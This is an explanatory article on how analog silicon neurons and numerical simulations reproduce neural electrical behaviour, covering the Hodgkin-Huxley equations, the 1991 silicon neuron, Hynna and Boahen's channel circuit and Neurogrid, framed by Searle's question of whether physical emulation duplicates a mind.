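# Analog silicon neurons and numerical brain simulation: does physical emulation duplicate a mind?

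## How a neuron works electrically, and two ways to reproduce it

Analog silicon neurons are transistor circuits whose voltages rise and fall as a living nerve cell's voltage does. Some run a thousand or more times faster than a brain. A numerical brain simulation is a computer program that calculates numbers representing a nerve cell's voltages. Both start from the same few equations, and neuroscientists and chip designers use both to study nervous systems and to build computers that work somewhat like them. The difference between the two bears on a dispute in the philosophy of mind. The American philosopher John Searle distinguished simulating a mind from duplicating it. A simulation describes what a brain does, whereas a duplicate would share the brain's power to produce thought and experience. A program that calculates neural voltages is a simulation in his sense, but a circuit that physically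 has those voltages is harder to classify.

### The membrane, the spike and the synapse

A neuron receives signals from other cells, adds them up, and sends out its own signal when the sum is large enough. These electrical signals depend on the cell's membrane, an insulating film a few millionths of a millimetre thick. The salty fluid on either side conducts electricity, so the membrane and fluid together form a capacitor, a component that stores charge. The voltage across a capacitor equals the stored charge divided by the capacitance, C. Positive charge entering the neuron collects on the inner face of the membrane and raises the voltage there. At rest, the inside of a typical neuron is about 70 millivolts (mV) below the outside.

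Proteins called ion channels span the insulating membrane and let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through. Each channel acts as a conductor, so the current through it equals its conductance g (the reciprocal of resistance) times the difference between the membrane voltage and the reversal potential E, the voltage at which the net flow stops. The squid giant axon, the nerve fibre on which physiologists worked this out, has three types of channel: leakage, sodium and potassium. According to University of St Andrews teaching notes, the leakage channels have a low, constant conductance. The conductances of the sodium and potassium channels depend on the membrane voltage.

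That dependence produces the spike, or action potential, a pulse of about a millisecond with which neurons signal. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further, which opens more of them. Once the inside of the cell is positive, slower potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls back to rest. The cell then cannot fire again for a short refractory period. In many cells, the spike starts at a threshold between −55 and −50 mV, according to the University of Nottingham lecture notes *The Hodgkin-Huxley model*.

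The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses it triggers the release of a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. A small current then flows there for some milliseconds, pushing that cell towards its threshold or away from it. Modellers usually simplify this by having each arriving spike start a current that decays exponentially. The initial size of that current is the weight of the synapse. Much of a network's learning consists of changes to these weights.

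### The membrane equation and the Hodgkin-Huxley model

Current that enters a cell can do two things. It can charge the membrane or it can leak out again. The textbook section *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, from Neuronal Dynamics, derives the simplest useful model from this bookkeeping alone:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I

Here V is the membrane voltage, dV/dt is its rate of change, and I is the current from synapses or an experimenter's electrode. The term −g(V − E) is the leak, which pulls V back towards its resting value E and grows with the distance between them. When the input stops, that distance shrinks exponentially, falling to about 37 percent of its starting value in one time constant. The time constant is C divided by g, which is around 10 milliseconds (ms) for a typical neuron.

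The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds a rule to this equation. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and V drops to a reset value, as if the capacitor had lost a fixed amount of charge. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* traces the idea to a capacitor circuit that Louis Lapicque proposed in the early twentieth century, based on experiments with frog nerves. The model leaves out the shape of the spike. *Neuronal Dynamics* defends this omission because all the spikes of a given neuron look roughly alike, so only their presence and timing can carry information.

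Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, put a mechanism where the rule stands. Their equation for the squid axon has a separate term for each type of current:

C dV/dt = −g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L) + I

The three g's are the maximum conductances for sodium, potassium and the leak. The gating variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1, and each moves towards a value that depends on V, as does its speed. When the voltage rises enough, m grows quickly and sodium flows in. The other two variables change more slowly, with h falling to shut off the sodium current and n growing to let potassium out. On today's voltage scale, EPFL, a Swiss technical university, gives reversal potentials of 50 mV for sodium and −77 mV for potassium, so the sodium current drives the voltage up towards 50 mV and the potassium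 current brings it back down. The equations produce the threshold, spike and refractory period without an added reset, but they form a system of four coupled differential equations instead of one.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these equations to currents they had measured, without knowing what in the membrane conducted them. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a historical review, notes that none of their five 1952 papers mentions ion channels. The equations specify how the conductances change with voltage and time, but not what produces the changes. Anything whose conductances change in the same way satisfies them, so an engineer can use a transistor where the cell has a protein.

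### One pulse, calculated

An example neuron has a capacitance of 200 picofarads (pF), a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens (nS) and a resting voltage of −70 mV. Its time constant is 200 pF divided by 10 nS, or 20 ms. At the squid axon's standard capacitance of one microfarad per square centimetre, its membrane would have an area of about 0.02 square millimetres. The neuron receives a current of 200 picoamps (pA) for 10 ms, and then none.

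A computer cannot calculate a continuous curve at every instant, so a program moves along it in steps. The oldest way to do this is the forward Euler method, which Jordan, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic architectures as numerical solvers for computational neuroscience*, write as x(t+h) = x(t) + h·f(t, x(t)). The new value is the old value plus the step length, h, times the present rate of change, which the method treats as constant until the next step. With steps of 5 ms and a capacitance of 200 pF, each picoamp of net current shifts the voltage by 0.025 mV in each step, and four steps are easy to calculate by hand.

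| Step | Input (pA) | Leak (pA) | Change in V (mV) | V at end of step (mV) | Exact V (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | 200 | 0 | +5.00 | −65.00 | −65.58 |
| 5–10 ms | 200 | 50 | +3.75 | −61.25 | −62.13 |
| 10–15 ms | 0 | 87.5 | −2.19 | −63.44 | −63.87 |
| 15–20 ms | 0 | 65.6 | −1.64 | −65.08 | −65.23 |

In the second step, for example, the voltage is already 5 mV above rest, so the leak current is 10 nS times 5 mV, or 50 pA. That leaves 150 pA to charge the membrane, and multiplying 150 by 0.025 gives a rise of 3.75 mV. The last column comes from the exact solution, which exists because the equation is so simple. At the peak, the hand calculation is 0.88 mV too high. Ten steps of 1 ms would reduce that error to 0.16 mV, since the Euler method's error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size. But smaller steps can't reduce the error indefinitely because, as Jordan and colleagues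 explain, every addition on a computer of limited precision also introduces a rounding error, and smaller steps mean more additions.

The pulse in the table never brings the voltage near the threshold of −50 mV, so this neuron does not fire. A steady 300 pA would drive the voltage towards −40 mV, crossing the threshold after about 22 ms. The program would then record a spike, reset V to −70 mV and continue.

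*From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (2026) defines a simulation as the series of computations of a model's state transitions over time. The table is such a series, with four transitions. A supercomputer or a person with a pencil could produce it, and either could pause between steps. The table contains no value for the moment 7 ms after the start, and nothing in it has a voltage of −61.25 mV. A digital computer does contain voltages, but they encode the digits of the number, so doubling the neuron's simulated deflection does not double any of them.

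### The same pulse in a resistor and a capacitor

The physical version is a real 200 pF capacitor in parallel with a 100-megohm resistor, whose conductance is 10 nS. A battery in series with the resistor holds the resting voltage at −70 mV. A current of 200 pA for 10 ms delivers 2 pC of charge, which would raise the voltage by 10 mV if none escaped. Some leaks through the resistor during the pulse, so the voltage peaks 7.87 mV above rest, at −62.13 mV. With ideal components, the voltage matches the last column of the table at every moment, including 7 ms. The voltage changes continuously, so there is no step length to choose, and the circuit stores no numbers and performs no multiplication.

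The equation describes both this circuit and the membrane because in both, charge is conserved and the leak current is proportional to the voltage across the leak. An engineer can use the equation to predict what the circuit will do, and a physiologist can use it to predict what the cell will do, but the predictions play no part in moving the charge.

We can choose component values that make the circuit run faster. With a 100-kilohm resistor and the same capacitor, the time constant becomes 20 microseconds. A 200-nanoamp pulse lasting 10 microseconds then produces a curve of the same shape and height in a thousandth of the time. Chip designers speed up analog neurons in much the same way. *Six Networks on a Universal Neuromorphic Computing Substrate* describes Spikey, a chip with 384 analog neurons, whose small components give it time constants about 10,000 times shorter than those of biological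 neurons.

A resistor and a capacitor reproduce only the passive part of a neuron. A working silicon neuron also needs transistors, either for the threshold and reset or for conductances that change with voltage. A programmer can reduce the Euler method's errors by shortening the time step, but a silicon neuron's errors arise because its components differ slightly from one another and drift with temperature and time, so an engineer has to measure and adjust the circuits.

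### Names for the two kinds of reproduction

The target of a simulation, emulation or model is the cell or brain it represents. Numerical simulation calculates numbers that stand for the target's states, usually in small time steps. Physical emulation uses a system whose own voltages and currents follow the same equations as the target's. A silicon neuron, an analog transistor circuit built to behave electrically like a nerve cell, is a physical emulation of a neuron. Either kind of reproduction is a duplication if it has the target's causal powers that matter for the phenomenon in question and does not just describe them.

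Engineers do not use the words "emulation" and "simulation" consistently. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, present their analog chip from Heidelberg as a physical emulation, while the Stanford team behind Neurogrid, a system with a million analog neurons, calls its machine a simulator. The BrainScaleS-2 paper insists that while the chip runs, "no differential equation gets solved". A decade earlier, *Is a 4-Bit Synaptic Weight Resolution Enough?* described analog circuits of the same general type as solving the neuron equations "intrinsically". Both papers describe the same behaviour but disagree over whether a thing that obeys an equation thereby solves it. If it does, the membrane of every living neuron is also a solver, and the word "solve" no longer separates calculation from anything else.

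Researchers who hope to copy whole brains distinguish simulation from emulation differently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as matching the outputs of its target, and an emulation as matching them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. By that standard, a program on an ordinary digital computer can be an emulation, and even the four-line table arguably counts as one, because it tracks the charge and the leak that produce the voltage. *Emulated muscle spindle and spiking afferents validates VLSI neuromorphic hardware* also uses the word "emulation" for work on programmable digital hardware. Calling a machine a simulation or an emulation therefore cannot settle whether it duplicates anything.

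The term "neuromorphic", which describes hardware modelled on nervous systems, has widened in the same way. The field began with the work of Carver Mead's group at Caltech in the 1980s. *Digital neuromorphic technology* (Furber, 2023) recounts that the group built on a similarity between the equations for ions flowing in a neuron and those for charge carriers flowing in a transistor. Many later neuromorphic chips are digital and solve the equations with digital hardware or software. Furber writes that digital chips can use the newest manufacturing processes and behave repeatably, while analog chips are inherently more energy-efficient. Jordan and colleagues classify current digital spiking chips as forward Euler solvers, which means they do the same kind of calculation as the table above, but fast and in parallel. Engineers also continue to design analog circuits. The slides for *Neuromorphic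 Intelligence* (Indiveri, 2025), a talk by the Zurich engineer Giacomo Indiveri, include a spiking neuron circuit with parts labelled for sodium, potassium and leak. Many machines combine analog and digital parts. In BrainScaleS-2, the neurons are analog, but spikes travel between them as digital packets and each synapse stores its weight in six bits.

The debate over such machines draws on further terms from electronics, physics and philosophy.

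| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Subthreshold operation | Running a transistor below its normal switching voltage, where current depends exponentially on voltage |
| Device mismatch | Differences that arise in manufacture between transistors of identical design |
| Speed-up factor | How many times faster than the biological original an emulation or simulation runs |
| Uniform rescaling | Changing every duration in a process by the same factor, so that order and proportions stay the same |
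| Medium independence | The property of a process that one can specify without naming any particular physical material or magnitude |
| Observer-relative | True of a thing only because someone interprets or uses it in a certain way |
| Analogue simulation | In physics, the study of an inaccessible system through experiments on another system that obeys the same equations |
| Mortal computation | The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's name for computation whose learned parameters work only on the one piece of hardware that learned them |

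The capacitor in the example physically charges and discharges, as a neuron's membrane does, though it contains no sodium, proteins or living cells. Is an analog neuron more like a computer simulation of a fire, which burns nothing however exact its numbers for the heat, or like a second real fire, which burns whatever is near it?

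## The 1991 silicon neuron: transistor currents in place of ion channels

Whether physical emulation duplicates a mind depends partly on how much of a neuron's physics a transistor circuit can share. Carver Mead, whose group at Caltech started the neuromorphic field, thought it could share the essentials. He came to that view by asking why computers use so much more energy than brains.

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead calculated that a microprocessor of the day used about a ten-millionth of a joule per operation. He estimated that the brain used roughly a billionth as much, counting each spike that arrives at a synapse as one operation. The comparison is crude because a synapse and a digital multiplier do different things, but a factor of a billion leaves a lot of room for error.

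Mead attributed most of the difference to how engineers used transistors, since switching a single transistor took only about a millionth of the energy of a whole digital operation. Most of the energy went into charging wires, which increased the energy used by a factor of about 100. Each operation also switched some 10,000 transistors, because digital designers treat a transistor as an on-off switch and so need thousands of them to perform multiplication.

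A transistor's current varies smoothly with its voltages, and Mead proposed to compute with that variation directly. Currents that meet at a wire add up, because charge is conserved. A capacitor sums a current over time, and a transistor can compute an exponential function. Mead argued that nerve tissue can perform the same operations, and he used the term "neuromorphic" for systems that combine them according to the nervous system's principles of organisation.

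Misha Mahowald, a student in his group, had already built one. In her silicon retina, each light sensor drives one node of a hexagonal network of resistors, so the voltage at a node settles at a weighted average of the light nearby. Each pixel outputs the difference between its sensor's signal and that average, which brings out edges. The chip reproduced several well-known optical illusions, though differences between its transistors left a random pattern in the output even under uniform light. Mead estimated that chips of this type used about 10,000 times less energy per operation than digital chips made with the same technology, but about 100,000 times more than the brain.

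He also claimed, much more broadly, that electronics could emulate anything the nervous system does "if we understand the principles of neural information processing". That condition has turned out to be demanding. Mead looked back on the retinas and cochleas his group had got to work, but said "it's a much bigger task than I had thought going in" (HPCwire, 2013).

### Electrons and proteins at an energy barrier

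The case for building a neuron out of transistors rests on statistical physics. The usual type of transistor has two regions rich in mobile electrons, the source and the drain, with a strip of silicon between them called the channel (unrelated to an ion channel). A third terminal, the gate, lies above the channel, insulated from it by a thin layer of oxide. Electrons in the source must cross an energy barrier to enter the channel, and few have enough thermal energy to do so.

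According to the Boltzmann distribution, the fraction of particles with enough energy to cross a barrier at a steady temperature falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. For particles that carry one elementary charge, it falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 25 millivolts (mV) of barrier at room temperature. Engineers call this voltage the thermal voltage, U_T.

A positive voltage on the gate lowers the barrier. Only part of any change in the gate voltage reaches the silicon surface, a fraction κ (kappa) of about 0.7, so the barrier drops by κ times the change. If the source is at zero volts and the drain is at least 100 mV higher, hardly any electrons come back the other way, and the current from drain to source is

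I = I₀ exp(κV_g/U_T)

where V_g is the gate voltage and I₀ is the current at a gate voltage of zero. Raising V_g by 60 mV gives an exponent of 0.7 × 60/25, or 1.68, which multiplies the current by about 5.4. This is subthreshold operation. At higher gate voltages the electrons' own charge starts to limit the flow, and the current grows roughly with the square of the voltage instead.

An ion channel also has a barrier to cross. The protein switches between a closed shape and an open one, and as it does so, charged parts of it move through the electric field across the membrane. Biophysicists summarise this movement as an effective gating charge, z, the number of elementary charges that would have to cross the whole membrane to have the same effect. A change in membrane voltage therefore changes the energy difference between the two shapes by z times as much as it would for a single charge.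 Applying the Boltzmann distribution to the two shapes gives the probability that a channel is open:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(V − V_½)/U_T))

V_½ is the voltage at which half the channels are open. Well below V_½, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so P is very nearly exp(z(V − V_½)/U_T). That is the transistor's equation with z in place of κ.

Channels are much more sensitive to voltage than the transistor, though. With a gating charge of 4, a rise of 60 mV gives an exponent of 9.6 and multiplies the open probability by about 15,000. The transistor would need a rise of about 340 mV to multiply its current by that much. The factor of 15,000 applies only while nearly all the channels are closed. A channel that is open one-millionth of the time would rise to about 1.5 percent, but one that starts at 1 percent would rise only to 99 percent.

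Mead compared the electrons in a transistor to the ions in nerve tissue. The engineer Chris Diorio, who worked with him on transistors that learn, draws the same parallel, noting that both particles are in thermal equilibrium with their surroundings and meet energy barriers. But a sodium ion carries only one charge. If the exponential rise of current with voltage came from single ions climbing a barrier, 60 mV could multiply the current by 11 at most. The steeper rise in real channels requires several charges in the channel protein to move together. Mathematically, then, the transistor's electrons correspond to the parts of the protein that open the channel, not to the sodium that flows through it.

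### The circuit

In *A silicon neuron* (*Nature*, 1991), Mahowald and the neuroscientist Rodney Douglas attributed the circuit's efficiency to the similarity between the physics of conduction in silicon devices and in biological membranes. Their patent, *Silicon neuron*, describes the circuits in much more detail and presents them as a construction kit. An engineer starts from the measured properties of a cell's membrane and assembles one circuit module for each component.

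The membrane is a capacitor made of two layers of silicon film. In the module for an ionic current, one transistor connects this capacitor to a supply wire held at the ion's reversal potential. A pair of transistors controls how well the first one conducts, and a filter delays the pair's response to the membrane voltage.

The pair does the work of the channel's gating. Its two transistors share a fixed bias current, and most of it goes through whichever has the higher gate voltage. Since each transistor's current is exponential in its gate voltage, the share that goes through the first is

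I₁/I_b = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(V₁ − V₂)/U_T))

where I_b is the bias current and V₁ and V₂ are the two gate voltages. If V₂ stays fixed and V₁ follows the membrane voltage, this is the equation for the open probability of a channel, with κ for the gating charge and V₂ for the half-open voltage. The bias current sets the maximum conductance. An engineer can adjust both V₂ and the bias current from outside the chip.

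The potassium current needs one such pair, but the sodium current needs two, because sodium channels open and then shut down while the voltage is still high. The second pair responds to a more delayed copy of the membrane voltage, and its output is subtracted from the first pair's output.

A spike then develops much as it does in the squid axon. An input current charges the capacitor until the first sodium pair switches on the sodium transistor. Current from the 3.0-volt sodium supply raises the voltage, which makes the pair turn the transistor on more strongly. Delayed copies of the voltage then reach the other two pairs. One shuts off the sodium transistor, and the other opens the path to the 1.5-volt potassium supply, draining the capacitor.

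The two supplies are 1.5 volts apart, ten times the voltage range of a real neuron, which Douglas and Mahowald take to be about −100 to +50 mV. They chose this factor because the transistor responds less steeply to voltage than the channel does. If the channel has a gating charge of 7 and the transistor has a κ of 0.7, the silicon neuron needs ten times the voltage change to open the same fraction of its channels. On this scale, a resting voltage of −70 mV becomes 1.8 volts and a threshold of −50 mV becomes 2.0 volts.

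The circuit doesn't follow the Hodgkin-Huxley equations term by term. Their sodium current contains the product m³h, but the preferred silicon version subtracts inactivation from activation, because subtraction gives the designer an extra parameter to adjust. The circuit's potassium current uses the first power of its gating variable instead of the fourth. The conducting transistor also isn't a true resistor, because its current levels off when the voltage across it is large. The silicon neuron obeys the membrane equation, since its capacitor sums the currents that reach it, but it follows the equations for the individual currents only in their general shape. It therefore physically emulates a neuron in a looser sense than the resistor and capacitor emulate a passive membrane.

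### Its spikes beside a cortical neuron's

Sodium and potassium currents are enough to produce a spike, but many neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, also slow their firing when a stimulus continues. To imitate a pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron there, Douglas and Mahowald added three more currents: a calcium current that switches on at low voltages, a potassium current that grows as calcium builds up inside the cell, and a brief potassium current, called the A-current, that delays firing.

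The calcium build-up slows the cell down. In a living neuron, each spike lets in a little calcium, which the cell soon binds or removes. At high firing rates the calcium accumulates and switches on an extra potassium current that opposes the input. In the chip, each spike adds a small charge to a second capacitor, and this charge gradually leaks away. The capacitor's voltage represents the calcium concentration and controls the potassium current.

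Mahowald and Douglas compared the silicon neuron's response to an injected current with that of a neuron from a cat's visual cortex. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper on what a duplicate would have to share with its target, reproduces the two traces. The spikes look alike, but the scale bar represents 1 V for the chip and 100 mV for the cell. The patent also compares how each neuron's firing rate adapts over time and depends on the size of the current.

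The likeness is stronger evidence because nobody designed the circuit to produce a particular pattern of spikes. Douglas and Mahowald stress that the builder need never know the cell's input-output behaviour, because the pattern results from the modules acting together, as it does from the channels in a cell. However, the builder can adjust the maximum conductances, thresholds and time constants, and so many adjustments make it less surprising that some setting resembles a given cell. Injecting current into the cell body is also a simple test. A pyramidal cell normally receives its input through thousands of synapses spread over a branching tree, and a matching response to injected current doesn't guarantee a matching response to synaptic input.

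The silicon neuron took up less than 0.1 square millimetres and used 60 microwatts, including the amplifiers that measured it. Subthreshold currents made the small size possible. With the capacitors available in the chip's manufacturing process, the 200-picofarad membrane of the earlier example would alone cover about 0.4 square millimetres. A 10-picofarad capacitor needs a twentieth of the area, and it keeps the 20-millisecond time constant if the leak conductance is also a twentieth as large, at 0.5 nanosiemens. Transistors below threshold easily pass currents that small. Douglas and Mahowald estimated that their circuits could in principle run about a million times faster than a neuron, but they kept them at biological speed so that the chip could respond to outside events as they happened.

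### Hynna and Boahen's channel

The speed of a Hodgkin-Huxley gating variable depends on the membrane voltage, but the filters in the 1991 neuron had fixed time constants. In the squid axon, the time constant for sodium inactivation is about 8 milliseconds just below the spike threshold and about 1 millisecond at the peak of the spike, so no single value is right at both voltages. A value that is too short below threshold makes the sodium channels shut down early and shrinks the spike, while one that is too long at the peak widens it.

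Hynna and Boahen (2007), in *Thermodynamically Equivalent Silicon Models of Voltage-Dependent Ion Channels*, supplied the missing property with a circuit of eight transistors. They start from a gate with two states. Closed gates open at a rate α and open gates close at a rate β, so the open fraction u changes as

du/dt = α(1 − u) − βu

The fraction of open gates settles at α/(α + β), where α is the opening rate and β is the closing rate, with a time constant of 1/(α + β). The channel protein has to get over an energy barrier to open or close. A rise in voltage lowers the barrier to opening and raises the barrier to closing, so α grows exponentially while β shrinks.

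Both voltage dependences follow from this. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 per millisecond at some voltage. In the steady state, half the gates are open, and the time constant is 1 millisecond. If a rise in voltage quadruples α to 2 per millisecond and cuts β to a quarter, or 0.125 per millisecond, the open fraction settles at 94 percent and the time constant falls to 0.47 milliseconds. An equal drop from the original voltage swaps the two rates, so the open fraction settles at 6 percent and the time constant is again 0.47 milliseconds. Plotted against voltage, the steady-state open fraction is an S-shaped curve and the time constant is a bell-shaped one.

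Hynna and Boahen used one transistor for the opening rate and another for the closing rate, and connected both to one capacitor. The opening transistor's gate follows the membrane voltage, and the transistor's current charges the capacitor. The closing transistor's gate receives an inverted copy of the membrane voltage, and that transistor's current drains the capacitor.

The difficulty is that the equation multiplies each rate by a fraction of the gates, and multiplication takes extra circuitry. They got round it by letting the capacitor's voltage stand for the logarithm of u. Dividing the equation by u gives

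d(ln u)/dt = α(1/u − 1) − β

On the right-hand side, β is no longer multiplied by anything. The factor (1/u − 1) needs no extra circuitry, because the opening transistor's current depends exponentially on the voltage of the capacitor it is attached to, and the exponential of minus a logarithm is 1/u. At the output, another transistor's exponential response converts the logarithm back into a current. One more transistor limits the opening rate, and four others make the inverted copy of the membrane voltage.

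Hynna and Boahen had the circuit manufactured and tested it with a voltage clamp, which holds the membrane voltage at a chosen level and records the resulting current. Hodgkin and Huxley had used the same method on the squid axon. When Hynna and Boahen swept the voltage slowly, the steady state traced the expected S-curve, half open at 423 mV. The ratio of open to closed changed by a factor of e for every 28.8 mV, compared with about 28 mV in theory. When they stepped the voltage, the output approached its new level at a speed that depended on the step. Their fitted curve for the time constant peaks at about 0.9 milliseconds and falls to about 0.04 milliseconds at high voltages.

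One fitted parameter, which sets how gradually the bell falls on its low-voltage side, was about 72 mV, well below the theoretical value of 125 mV. Hynna and Boahen had little data on that side because every step started from the same low voltage. They also suspected that κ varies slightly within the chip.

The circuit reproduces the general form of a channel's behaviour more accurately than its numerical values. A channel with a gating charge of 4 changes its ratio of open to closed by a factor of e about every 6 mV, more than four times as steeply as the test circuit. External voltages can shift the S-curve and change the height of the bell, but the steepness depends on κ, which is fixed when the chip is made. The output current is also proportional to u raised to the power κ, where κ is about 0.7, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley's potassium current requires a fourth power. Whole-number powers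 are possible, but they take many more transistors.

The design was attractive largely because it was compact. Its simplest form, described in a 2006 conference paper by Hynna and Boahen, *Neuronal Ion-Channel Dynamics in Silicon*, used two transistors and an inverter. The 2007 paper estimates that a simple silicon neuron with one such channel and one synapse would take up 330 square micrometres, so about 30,000 would fit on ten square millimetres of silicon. Other designers preferred flexibility. *Biophysical Neural Spiking, Bursting, and Excitability Dynamics in Reconfigurable Analog VLSI* (2011) describes NeuroDyn, a chip with only four neurons and twelve synapses but programmable channel kinetics. Changing one conductance, which governs the recovery of a calcium current, switched a neuron from steady firing to bursts of spikes.

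### Where the parallel stops

Hynna and Boahen call the transistor a "thermodynamic isomorph" of a channel's gate, meaning that the same laws relate voltage, energy barrier and rate in both. Their measurements support this claim within the limits of the fit. But the claim is about the form of the laws, and two things can follow the same law while different events happen inside them. In their circuit, the net current onto the capacitor represents the rate of change of the open fraction divided by the open fraction, and the charge on the capacitor represents the logarithm of that fraction.

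The 1991 neuron mixes quantities that it shares with a cell and quantities that only stand for something in a cell.

| In the cell | In the 1991 silicon neuron | Same physical quantity? |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane voltage | Voltage on a capacitor, with a range ten times as large | Yes |
| Sodium current | Current from the 3.0-volt supply | Yes, but with different carriers |
| Fraction of sodium channels open | Difference between two transistor currents | No |
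| Calcium concentration | Voltage on a second capacitor | No |
| Transmitter concentration at a synapse | Voltage on another capacitor | No |

The rows for concentrations show how much chemistry the circuit leaves out. Calcium ions that enter a cell both carry charge and act as a chemical signal. The chip has only one kind of charge carrier, and a current counts as "sodium" or "calcium" because of the supply wire it comes from and the transistor that controls it. To get the chemical effect, Douglas and Mahowald had to add a separate circuit, with its own setting for how much "calcium" each spike delivers. Every further ion whose concentration matters would need another one. The chip has only the chemical effects its designers included, while a cell's channels also respond to substances that nobody has thought to represent in a circuit.

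If voltage acted on the channel protein's energy barriers in simple proportion, α or β would become enormous at extreme voltages and the time constant would shrink towards zero, which does not happen in cells. Destexhe and Huguenard (2000), in *Nonlinear thermodynamic models of voltage-dependent currents*, obtained more accurate models by including effects such as the mechanical constraints imposed by the protein's structure. They tested the approach on a calcium current in neurons of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Hynna and Boahen dealt with the same problem by adding a transistor in series to limit the current. Both methods keep the time constant above a minimum, so someone who measured only the time constant could not tell which mechanism was responsible.

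A single ion channel opens and closes at random, and P is only the fraction of time it spends open. Mead pointed out that membranes use channels in large populations, just as transistors use electrons, and in a large patch of membrane the randomness mostly averages out. If 10,000 channels are each open a tenth of the time, about 1,000 are open at any moment, give or take 30. With 100 channels the number is 10, give or take 3, and a fluctuation that large can decide whether a cell near its threshold fires. A transistor current of 100 picoamps delivers about 620,000 electrons in a millisecond, so the randomness of their arrival changes the total by only about a tenth of a percent. To reproduce the irregularity of a small group of channels, a designer would have to add a source of noise.

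The Boltzmann parallel holds for transistors in general, including those in a computer that calculates a neuron's voltage step by step. This is another limit of the parallel, and it matters more for the comparison with numerical simulation. Diorio accepts this and concludes that brains and digital computers differ in how they use similar physics. A digital circuit ignores nearly all of a transistor's possible states and uses only the two extremes. Its transistors still have an exponential relation between voltage and current, but its voltages only encode digits. In the silicon neuron, the voltage on the capacitor controls the sodium current, which in turn charges the capacitor. If the silicon neuron has a better claim than a program to duplicate anything in a cell, the claim rests on this feedback loop.

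## Neurogrid: a million analog neurons at biological speed

The feedback loop in the 1991 neuron links the voltage and currents of a single cell, but a neuron in the cortex also sends spikes to thousands of others. The brain spreads this wiring over three dimensions, and a flat chip has little room for it. Kwabena Boahen, who co-designed the 2007 channel circuit, and his group at Stanford built Neurogrid to address this problem. It is a circuit board about the size of an iPad, with 16 identical chips called Neurocores. Each chip has up to 256 by 256 silicon neurons, for a total of up to 1,048,576.

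The group's 2014 paper in *Proceedings of the IEEE* reports that the board can simulate a million neurons with billions of synaptic connections in real time, using three watts. According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), the designers matched the time constants to the signals they wanted to process and operated transistors below threshold to emulate neurons and synapses directly. *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (2017) describes Neurogrid as probably closest in spirit to what Mead meant by "neuromorphic".

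The case for building Neurogrid was that ordinary computers simulated brain activity slowly and used far more power than the brain. According to the team's figures, reported by the Stanford writer Abate in *Stanford scientists create circuit board modeled on the human brain* (2014), a personal computer ran a model on the scale of a mouse's cortex 9,000 times slower than the animal's brain works and drew 40,000 times as much power. At that speed and power, it used 360 million times as much energy for each second of brain activity.

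The team took the 9,000-fold figure in that comparison from Spaun, not from a reconstruction of a mouse's cortex. Spaun is a model with 2.5 million neurons that Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues built to look at images and carry out tasks, as described in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*. Gizmodo reported that it needed about 2.5 hours of computer time, or 9,000 seconds, for each simulated second. The comparison did not involve Neurogrid, although a newspaper report by Molloy (2014), *'Human brain' circuit board works 9,000 times faster than a PC*, credited the speed to Neurogrid's chips. Digital machines have since improved, and by 2021 the Stanford team was citing a graphics card that ran a larger model 510 times slower than real time.

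### From one neuron to its targets

Each silicon neuron has a circuit for the cell body, or soma, and can have a second one for its dendrites, the branches that receive input. Benjamin et al. (2021), in *Neurogrid simulates cortical cell-types, active dendrites, and top-down attention*, a retrospective by members of the team, describe the soma by an equation without physical units. Leaving out the synapses and the refractory period, it is

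τ dv/dt = −v + v²/2 + i

Here v is the voltage above rest divided by the distance from rest to threshold. With a resting voltage of −80 mV and a threshold of −50 mV, one unit of v is 30 mV. The time constant is τ, i is the input current on a matching scale, and v²/2 represents the sodium current. A small rise in v increases the leak more than the sodium current when v is below threshold, and the sodium current more than the leak when v is above it. If i stays above 0.5, the voltage has no steady value and climbs until the circuit registers a spike and resets. This soma is simpler than that of the 1991 neuron, which had separate circuits for switching the sodium current on and off.

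The spike then becomes a digital packet. If the neuron is in column 112, row 40 of chip 3, circuits on the chip send out that address as soon as it fires. Most large neuromorphic systems use this scheme, known as address-event representation. *A scalable multi-core architecture with heterogeneous memory structures* (2017) explains that the address is digital, while the interval between one neuron's successive packets carries the analog information. The packet needs no timestamp because it leaves when the neuron fires.

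A tree-shaped network connects the chips. The packet reaches a memory on an attached board, where the neuron's address selects a list of target positions, each the centre of a cortical column. In the brain, a column is a group of neurons stacked through the layers of the cortex. Each Neurogrid chip usually represents one layer or cell type, so a column consists of the neurons around the same position on several chips. For each target, the network copies the packet to every chip in the target's cortical area, and a small memory on each chip filters out the copies its layer does not need.

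On the remaining chips, the packet triggers a short pulse in the analog synapse circuit at column 60, row 200. The synapse's conductance rises during the pulse and then decays exponentially. The resulting signal spreads to the dendrites of surrounding neurons through a grid of transistors that behave like resistors, and it weakens with distance. If the voltage in one of these neurons' somas crosses the threshold, that neuron sends its own packet.

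### Why one circuit can do the work of many synapses

The synapse circuit follows an equation of the same form as the passive membrane:

τ dg/dt = −g + input

where g is the conductance and τ is now the time constant of the synapse. The equation is linear, meaning that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone. Take two synapses with time constants of 10 milliseconds. A spike at the first one raises its conductance by 1 unit, and 5 milliseconds later a spike at the second does the same. After another 5 milliseconds, 0.37 units remain at the first synapse and 0.61 at the second, a total of 0.97. A single circuit that received both spikes would have decayed to 0.61 when the second arrived, jumped to 1.61, and then decayed to 0.97 as well.

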